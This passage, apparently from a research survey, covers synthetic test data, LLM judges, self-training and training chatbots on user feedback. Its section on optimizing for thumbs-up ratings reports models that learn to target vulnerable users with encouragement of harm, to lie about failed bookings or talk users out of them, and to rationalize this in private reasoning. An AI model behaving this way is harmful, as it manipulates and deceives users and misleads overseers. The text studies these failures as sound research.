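This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong behaviours, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones, since a model instructed to behave oddly will probably do so more obviously than a model with a slight bad habit. The result also depends on which model plays the user. For one of the odd behaviours, becoming steadily more peppy, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points when Opus 4.1 played the user and by 1 point when GPT-5 did. A low score can therefore mean that the assistant behaves well or that the simulated user didn't push hard enough.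 If the shop compares two assistants this way, it should test both with the same models and settings.

### When related models write, answer and grade

Suppose the policy gives customers a year from delivery to claim a refund for faulty goods, but a language model assumes that the year starts on the day of purchase. If that model writes the expected answers, powers the assistant and grades the replies, the replies will match the expected answers and the assistant will pass, even though it refuses refunds that customers are owed. More tests from the same model won't reveal the mistake.

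STELLAR-E came close to this arrangement. Gemini models wrote and filtered the questions, one of the two models tested was also a Gemini model, and another Gemini model graded the answers. The results don't show a consistent advantage for Gemini. On the harder English questions, the generated test raised Llama's score more than Gemini's, but in Italian it raised Gemini's more. On Gill and colleagues' version of CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo gained 3 points on questions it had written, while GPT-4o gained 14. Bommarito had four language models identify the subjects of documents and also found that models had no consistent advantage on text from their own family.

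So a shared origin doesn't always make a test easier. The risk seems greater when models decide whether the test is any good, as they did for CHIMERA, a set of 9,225 problems in maths, science and other subjects. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, had GPT-5 write the problems and answers, and kept only those that both GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini approved. They then compared 200 of the problems with 200 by Gemini 3 Pro and 200 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by human experts. Two judges ranked one problem from each source at a time for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning, giving 3 points for first place and 1 for last:

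| Writer | Average from o4-mini | Average from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (CHIMERA) | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Human experts | 1.14 | 1.30 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human problem last at least 85% of the time. But a model with 4 billion parameters solved 37.5% of CHIMERA and only 7.3% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which makes it doubtful that the generated problems need deeper reasoning. The judges may have favored the complete, orderly wording that language models tend to produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the two sets cover different mixes of subjects, and the judges may be right that some human problems are less clear, which would also make them harder to answer.

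Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent self-preference by using different models as writers and judges. However, o4-mini had already approved every CHIMERA problem it ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not helped write or filter the problems, and it preferred GPT-5's even to those from a newer Gemini. So using a judge from another company doesn't by itself prove that generated tests are as good as human ones. Results from models that take the test, answers that code can check, and a sample that people have read are better evidence.

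### Using generated cases to refine a judge

Generated cases can also help a person notice that a judge's instructions are unclear. In *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), 24 practitioners at a large technology company wrote criteria for two judges, one to identify biased sentences in the news and one to label requests as polite, neutral or impolite. Each person refined one judge with a tool that generates test cases, including borderline ones, and the other by writing cases or choosing from ten real examples. Llama 3.3 70B generated the tool's cases and acted as the judge.

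People used an average of 9.1 cases with the tool and 5.2 by hand, in about the same time, and 83% preferred the tool. Before the session, they had labelled 20 separate examples for each task. The finished judges matched these labels 57% of the time when people had worked with generated cases and 59% when they had worked with hand-made or real ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there were so few people that, by a rough calculation, generated cases could have been anywhere from ten points worse to six points better.

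Neither method produced a good judge. Random guessing would have matched about 42% of the labels across the two tasks. On the cases people used to refine them, the judges had agreed with their users 85% of the time with the tool and 89% without it, so success on a handful of cases was a poor guide to how well a judge would do on others. Six people working by hand copied a particular example or topic into their criteria, compared with one using the tool, and this can make criteria too narrow. The more varied generated cases may have discouraged such copying, but they didn't improve the final agreement.

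### Learning from a stronger model

A team can turn a failure found in testing into training data. For the blender bug, the shop could generate several hundred messages about faulty goods, have a stronger model write the replies, use code to discard replies with the wrong decision, and train its assistant on the rest. Engineers call this distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the assistant as the student. The student can learn new skills from the teacher, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes, so it is important to filter the replies before training.

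Zhu and colleagues built CHIMERA for this purpose. Their student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, wrote a detailed solution to each problem. The student imitated only solutions whose final answer matched GPT-5's. It then practised by reinforcement learning. The averages below come from seven tests of maths and science, scored out of 100:

| Training data | Average score |
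|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 61.9 |
| OpenThoughts, about 114,000 problems with their original solutions | 41.2 |
| OpenThoughts, about 9,000 problems with solutions from the new teacher | 63.5 |
| CHIMERA, imitation only | 64.8 |
| CHIMERA, imitation and reinforcement learning | 66.0 |

Training on OpenThoughts, an older and much larger collection of generated solutions, made the student model far worse. Training on two other large collections had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such problems are too easy for a modern student model, since theirs already solved about 88% of the problems in several older collections.

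The third row suggests another cause. The same kind of problems helped slightly once the new teacher had rewritten the solutions. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the original solutions, scores lower than the untrained student on the maths tests, so it was probably weaker at maths than the student it was teaching. The rewritten sample also had fewer problems, which may have helped. Better problems made a difference too, since CHIMERA beat the rewritten sample by 2.5 points with the same teacher.

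Keeping only examples where GPT-5 and the teacher reach the same answer makes the answers more likely to be right, but both can make the same mistake. The filter can also keep faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. For the refund assistant, code could check the decision but not whether the reply explained it honestly.

### Training on a model's own outputs

A model can also improve without a teacher, by training on those of its own replies that pass a check. For example, if the assistant handles a difficult refund correctly in three attempts out of eight, training on those three can raise its success rate. This doesn't work if the assistant never succeeds, because there are no correct replies to train on. Without a check, training reinforces what the model already does, including its errors.

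In the last step of CHIMERA's training, the student attempted each problem eight times, and o4-mini compared its answers with the reference answers. The problems included some that the teacher had failed but the student had solved at least once in eight tries. This step raised the average from 64.8 to 66.0, a smaller gain than the 3 points from imitating the teacher. Most of the improvement was on competition maths, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam didn't change.

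Feng and colleagues linked this kind of practice to the search for harder tests. Their question-writers and the models taking the tests improved in turn, so the tests became harder as the models got better. On separate questions, the resulting models did 8.2% better on average than models trained on a fixed set of human or generated data. This suggests that continuing to generate data around a model's current weaknesses is more useful than generating it all at the start.

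Models can gradually lose skills as they train on their own outputs over several generations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this "model collapse" in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* and link it to uncontrolled use of generated data.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose one customer message in 1,000 is about a faulty replacement for a faulty blender. The shop trains each new model only on 1,000 messages from the previous one, and each model reproduces the proportions in its training data. The chance that the first batch contains no such message is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Later models can't bring back a missing case, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% by the fifth round. The average quality of the messages could stay the same throughout, because the loss affects only one message in 1,000.

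Removing wrong answers doesn't solve this problem because it can't restore missing cases. It can even speed up the loss if the model fails unusual cases more often, as GPT-4o apparently did with the novel programming exercises. But keeping the original human messages in every batch prevents a case from disappearing completely.

A judge that learns from its own verdicts can also get worse, as the Meta-Rewarding model did in its later rounds. A team that repeats self-training should therefore test the model from each round on the same human-labelled examples, score rare cases separately, and go back to an earlier version if either score falls.

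## Experiments on learning from user feedback

Users know things that a judge can't see, such as whether the refund ever arrived, but few click a button to give feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions. At that rate, the shop would get 10 to 30 ratings per 1,000 customers, many from delighted or furious people. Most experiments therefore look for feedback in what users write next.

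### What users say and leave out

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. The most common response was to rephrase or repeat the request. Others started a new conversation, switched to another chatbot or finished the job themselves. Several said they could tell that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, and some who were in a hurry did only a "gut check". Four of the five less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each habit is, but they help explain why so many complaints say little more than that an answer is "wrong".

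Even a vague complaint has some value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers by OpenAI's o3 to hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash put an error into each one, such as the wrong software library. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which knew what the error was, checked how often they fixed it:

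| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row, which corresponds to a thumbs-down, improved the smaller model's score by 10 points, while a full correction improved it by 32. Gains in a real product would probably be smaller, because every complaint in the experiment was true.

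### Finding feedback in conversation logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in 223 English conversations between people and chatbots. They found 101 examples in 77 of the conversations. The user rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out a mistake and explained it in 18, and only said that the answer was wrong in 13. The other 9 were praise.

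Other counts vary with the definition of feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found them in about 13% of conversations with more than one turn. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used WildChat but counted any repeated request that added a detail or a complaint. By that definition, 26.5% of all user messages contained feedback, and only 1.25% were praise.

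Complaints outnumber praise in all three studies. One likely reason is that users can get a better answer by correcting the system but gain nothing by thanking it. So five complaints for every thank-you in the shop's logs wouldn't mean that five in six replies were bad.

Researchers use language models to find feedback in conversations because there can be a million of them, too many for people to read. In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral their five categories of feedback and asked it to quote each instance. It found 58 of the 101 examples a human annotator had marked, along with 76 passages the annotator hadn't, though many of those were debatable. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a rubric with nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance,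 GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as good as the annotators' agreement with each other. Learning from conversations therefore still depends on an LLM judge, though recognising a complaint is easier than deciding whether it is justified.

The team also has to separate general faults from personal taste. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and a model trained on this feedback might start giving everyone vegan recipes. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It labeled 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone. A person checked 165 of the labels, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the rest.

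Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. A single model trained on all their complaints without accounting for this difference would probably learn to write at length, which would annoy the users who wanted concise answers.

### Training on complaints and corrections

A complaint identifies a bad reply but doesn't provide a good one. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new reply to match. The new reply, which the user never saw, became the preferred reply in a DPO pair, and the original became the rejected one. The researchers trained three small open models on the full dataset of 20,281 pairs.

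For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for which GPT-4 wrote two replies and chose the better one. This raised the scores almost as much as user feedback did. For Phi 3, one of the three models, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 15.4% to 32.4% with user feedback and to 30.5% with UltraFeedback. The gap was larger when Qwen 2 wrote its own training replies, with 36.1% for user feedback and 29.2% for UltraFeedback. But the two datasets also used different prompts, and the user-based one had longer conversations, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

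Jin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its own unsatisfactory replies after seeing the user's follow-up message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They trained a control model on new replies that Llama wrote without seeing the follow-up message. OpenAI's o3 then compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using conversations from 100 users and a summary of each user's preferences. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, the control 46.3% and the model trained on feedback 52.0%. About 14 points of the 19.5-point gain therefore came from retraining on new replies, and about 6 from the users' feedback.

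On AlpacaEval, which doesn't measure individual users' preferences, the feedback added only half a point. This makes sense if much of the feedback was about taste. In a study, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the control.

Filtering made more difference than the feedback itself. The researchers used reward models to discard rewrites that scored worse than the originals and pairs of low overall quality. Scores on the o3 test rose by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. Researchers still dispute whether conversational feedback is too noisy to train on, and here it produced little gain unless an automatic grader filtered it. Variety also helped, since data from 1,268 users worked better than a similar amount from ten.

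Jin and colleagues also tested mathematics, where average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in this test were simulated. Their comments came from a dataset in which people had already marked the faulty step in each solution, whereas a real user who needs help with a maths problem often can't find the mistake.

### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed the separate grader. Their method uses the model's ability to do better once it has read a complaint. It shows the model the original request together with the user's follow-up, and calculates how likely each word of the original reply would now be. The training signal for a word is

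log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it).

Suppose the refund assistant begins its denial with "Unfortunately", which had a probability of 40%. The customer answers that faulty goods have a one-year limit. Given that message, the probability falls to 5%, so the signal is log(0.05 / 0.40), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely in similar cases. Words that the complaint doesn't affect get a signal near zero. Whole replies also get a signal near zero when the user changes the subject, at least in the examples that the researchers inspected.

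They trained four small models on 14,000 of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests:

| Test | Graded by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Language model | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Language model | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | Language model | 13.7 | 16.2 |
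| IFEval, following exact instructions | Code | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | Answer key | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The results in the last two rows are valuable because they don't depend on a judge's preferences, but the gains are small. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so 1.1 points is about six more correct answers. All four models improved on IFEval, so luck is a less likely explanation. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the maths and coding questions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations, its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

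Training a model to copy the replies in such logs can make it much worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written the replies. The same problem complicates a result from Wang and colleagues, who compared learning from complaints with learning from praise. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer other replies to the disliked ones raised its score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, from 48.7 to 51.1. Training it to prefer the praised replies lowered its score to 37.9. Complaints may be more informative than praise, or a newer model may just have little to learn from replies that pleased ChatGPT's users some years ago.

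The word-by-word method can also adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, another language model both played a user who liked short, casual answers and judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone can't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

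### Mouse movements and eye gaze

Search engines have long learned from clicks, but a chatbot's answer often has nothing to click on. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried using mouse movements and eye gaze instead. They paid 59 online workers to ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics and recorded their mouse positions and, through their webcams, roughly where they were looking. The dataset covers 1,336 questions. For 695 of them, the workers chose between two answers shown side by side.

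Reward models given only the text predicted these choices 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used reading behaviour, such as how far down an answer someone got and how long they spent on it, reached 64%. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested the model on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

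They then used the predicted choices to train eight small models with DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Surprisingly, the workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because predictions, unlike the actual choices, come with a confidence level, so training can concentrate on the clearest cases.

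In a check on 30 prompts, human raters preferred responses from the model trained with mouse and gaze data to those from the model trained with text-based predictions, while GPT-4.1-mini scored the two equally. This is weak support because the raters didn't agree closely with each other. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and ordinary customers may skim. If the results do hold for ordinary customers, mouse data could provide a signal from almost everyone on a computer, but collecting it without clear consent would invade their privacy. It would also show only what held people's attention, and a customer might read a reply very carefully because it wrongly refused their request.

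### What a model learns from thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly to get good ratings. They used KTO, a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to simulated users, the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and the model trained on them. Llama 3 8B also played the users and rated the replies, except that GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings when the user was considering something harmful. There were four settings:

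| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tempted by drugs, theft or violence talks to a chatbot therapist | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| Someone asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
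| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama had already had safety training and behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice about harmful choices. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Predictably, a model learns to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. In the more important experiment, most of the simulated therapy users were sensible and rewarded good advice. The rest rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice,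 which earned it the most thumbs-ups. The model still learned to target these users in a further test where their descriptions no longer said that they were gullible.

### Attempts to prevent and detect it

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several instructions for the judge, including a general question about harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This kind of manipulation is harder for a judge or a user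 to recognise.

The GPT-4o-mini filter missed many of the subtler problems in the booking and harmful-choice settings. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the obvious problems, but the model being trained still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that it let through.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a team false confidence. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were unreliable anyway. They often showed no change after the harmful training, and when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that set off the behaviour. To find the behaviour, a team would have to read conversations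 with the kinds of users the model trained on, and look at small groups separately.

Asking the model to reason before replying didn't solve the problem either. When it encouraged a vulnerable user, it nearly always claimed in its private reasoning that this was for the user's own good.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

An obvious objection is that the experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, and they accept that the harmful-choice setting is unrealistic. They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give ratings like these, as the 2% experiment shows. They add that deploying such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. In support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which real people checked models' answers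 to factual and coding questions. After reinforcement learning, the models were better at convincing these people that wrong answers were right, although the training hadn't used their ratings.

This reply is convincing that the problem can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it would. The simulated users in each group gave fairly consistent ratings. In a real product, few people rate anything and their reasons vary, so the pattern would be harder to learn. However, a popular chatbot has so many users that even 2% of those who rate it could be many people.

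*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

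The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it still sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. The study shows that real users sometimes give high ratings to replies that may harm them, but it doesn't show that training on those ratings made Claude worse. Evidence on that question has to come from companies that have trained on user ratings, including Meta and OpenAI (with GPT-4o).

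### Ratings come before the consequences

Most of these failures happen because people rate what they can see at the time, which excludes errors in a tool they can't inspect and consequences that come later. In the booking setting, the user saw a friendly confirmation but couldn't see that the booking had failed. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Had these users rated the drafts when they first saw them, they might well have given them a thumbs-up.

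The shop can correct for some of this by waiting. If the assistant promises a refund, the team can ignore any thumbs-up until the payment appears in the database, and count the promise as a failure if the payment never appears. The team should also track how many customers who are owed a refund get one, because an assistant that talks people out of asking would make no false promises for the team to find. Advice about drugs or a relationship is harder to check, because no database records how it turned out and the harm may take months to appear.

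## Experiments that compare the signals directly

Most experiments so far have tested one signal at a time. The few that compare signals have produced conflicting results, most sharply about user feedback. Researchers disagree about whether a strong model writes a better second reply when it is given the user's complaint about the first.

### A dispute over complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used real complaints from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. For each reply that drew a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement from the user's original request alone and another after also reading the failed reply and the complaint. A reward model given only the original request scored the complaint-informed replacement higher in 19% of the LMSYS cases and 9% of the WildChat cases.

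That is partly expected. If someone asks for a plot and then adds "Could you label the y-axis?", a grader given only the first message has no basis for rewarding the label. But even when the reward model was also given the complaint, the informed replies won only 48% and 44% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench:

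| Logs and model | MT-Bench, complaint ignored | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint ignored | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

With training on the complaints, three of the four MT-Bench scores rose, but all four WildBench scores fell, one by 20 points. WildBench requests are about five times as long as MT-Bench ones and usually spell out what the user wants. The researchers suspect that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its responses worse when the instructions are already complete.

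Complaints didn't help much in choosing training examples either. On WildBench, models trained on new replies to randomly chosen requests did at least as well as models trained on new replies to requests that had drawn complaints.

Some of the trouble may come from how the team found the complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to search the logs. On 109 conversations that the researchers had fully labelled, 39% of the messages it identified as feedback weren't feedback. The training data therefore probably contained many ordinary follow-up questions, which a model would have treated as criticism. The experiment can't show whether the complaints were useless or just badly collected.

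### The reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that complaints do help and that the graders miss the benefit. In their experiment, described in the previous section, Gemini 3 Flash put errors into o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about maths and code. It made four damaged versions of each answer. One version left out an essential detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost the condition "inactive", so it would delete every account. The other versions swapped cause and effect, replaced a name with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and found 92% of them clearly wrong.

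Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer, once with a user-style correction and once without. The correction helped both models, but it helped Qwen much more, as the fix rates in the previous section show. The same models also revised 1,000 replies from real conversations. Gemini resolved 70% of complaints without reading them and 89% after reading them, while Qwen went from 26% to 53%.

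Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of each damaged answer without knowing what the error was. It preferred Gemini 3 Flash's uninformed revision 38% of the time and the informed one 27%, and called the rest ties. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because in most cases both revisions had fixed the error and the uninformed one may have been better in other ways. So the researchers picked out the cases in which only the informed revision had fixed it:

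| Reviser | Answers | Cases | Judge chose the fixed revision | Judge chose the unfixed one | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Damaged | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Damaged | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could detect these errors when the texts had no other differences. Shown an original answer and its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It had trouble comparing two full rewrites that differed in many places. The uninformed rewrites made more changes to tone and layout, and the researchers think the judge favored them for this polish.

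They also suspect that a model which can't find an error without help can't detect it when judging either. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's 574 pairs. Gemini chose the fixed revision 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the correction. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' theorem that a judge no better than the model it grades is of limited use. The suspected limit would also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on Qwen's revisions, since errors that are too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model are often easy for a much stronger one. In a small trial with another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the judge chose the fixed revisions 95.2% of the time, which fits the same explanation.

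### How much of the reply holds up

Gemini 3.1 Pro did both kinds of grading, but it was given the correction only when it decided whether a revision had fixed the error, not when it compared two revisions. So the experiment shows that this judge often misses an error that hasn't been pointed out to it, which is a narrower problem than being unable to recognise a good answer. The refund judge should be less prone to this because it has the policy and the order record to check against.

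The results on damaged answers are fairly solid. The fix grader's verdicts on 94 of them matched human verdicts with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On 63 real cases, the kappa was only 0.24. A real user who writes "that's wrong" doesn't say what would be right, so the grader has little to check against. A reply written to satisfy a complaint will also tend to look responsive to a grader given the same complaint, even if the user was mistaken. The 34% in the table depends on this weak measurement, so it deserves much less confidence than the 54.6%.

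Even the 54.6% is probably somewhat too low, because selecting cases where the fix grader passed one revision and failed the other also selects for the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of the uninformed revisions that had fixed the error, that would be about 50 of the 2,000 cases but a quarter of the 205 selected, and in those the judge could reasonably prefer either revision. Human comparisons would have settled the matter, but the researchers gave up after trying a few because the answers were long and covered too many specialities.

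The reply is also about revising answers and did not involve training a model. A judge that overlooks corrected errors could hide a gain from training, but that does not explain a 20-point fall on WildBench well, especially since the same GPT-4 grader recorded gains on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have shown that complaints contain information a strong model lacks. Tests that code can grade provide better evidence that training can use this information. Kleine Buening and colleagues found gains on one such test, which measures instruction following, but the gains were small.

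The case for a bare thumbs-down is even weaker. Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that an answer was wrong raised its fix rate by 3.4 points, or about 14 of the 400 answers in that test, which could be chance. On answers with cause and effect swapped, the model did slightly worse with this feedback than with none. A bare thumbs-down therefore does little to help a strong model repair an answer, though it may still help the team choose which answers to read.

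### What a fixed budget buys

A team with a budget for training data has to decide whether to pay people to compare replies or have models do it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on an older project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. A synthetic comparison cost them 1.0 cent for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. For general helpfulness, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

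Nearly all the money spent on synthetic data went to judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while labelling them cost $1,053, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair to reduce noise and position bias. With a single vote, labelling would have cost about a twentieth of a cent per pair.

Banerjee and colleagues compared synthetic and human preference data by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each source, first to imitate the preferred replies and then with DPO. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played users with randomly chosen personas, answered them, and wrote two versions of the last reply. Qwen3-32B picked the better one. The human data came from existing collections, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers measured how often each trained model's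 reply beat a reference reply.

Synthetic data produced most of its gain in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Olmo 3 7B got worse, with its win rate falling from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Over the same range, the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, which is easy to monitor. Models trained on human examples from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting point up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 examples, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not for Olmo.

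On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen already won 41% of comparisons before training, and small amounts of human data damaged it:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

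Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data, and the mixed models nearly always did worse than the better of the two models trained on a single source. Even at 99%, the remaining $130 bought more synthetic helpfulness examples than the other $12,870 bought human ones.

### Who graded the budget experiment

A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the comparisons behind all these win rates. To check it, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. This is reasonable support for the judge, but the sample is small. A preference shared by the labelling judge and the grading judge would also favour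 synthetic data in every comparison.

A weakness of the result on summaries is that synthetic data may have won because it led to shorter summaries. The grading prompt told the judge to treat conciseness almost as a prerequisite, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against 213 for models trained on the human comparisons. The paper correctly cites these lengths as evidence that synthetic data didn't win because of long replies.

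The two sources differ in their replies as well as their labels. The synthetic replies came from a model already trained to be a good assistant, so imitating them could give a base model a quick early gain regardless of how good the judge's verdicts were. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI verdicts, people rated the resulting models about equally helpful. The advantage of synthetic data at a fixed budget therefore probably comes from the larger amount of data and from the model that wrote the replies. It doesn't necessarily mean that one AI verdict is as good as one human verdict on harder tasks.

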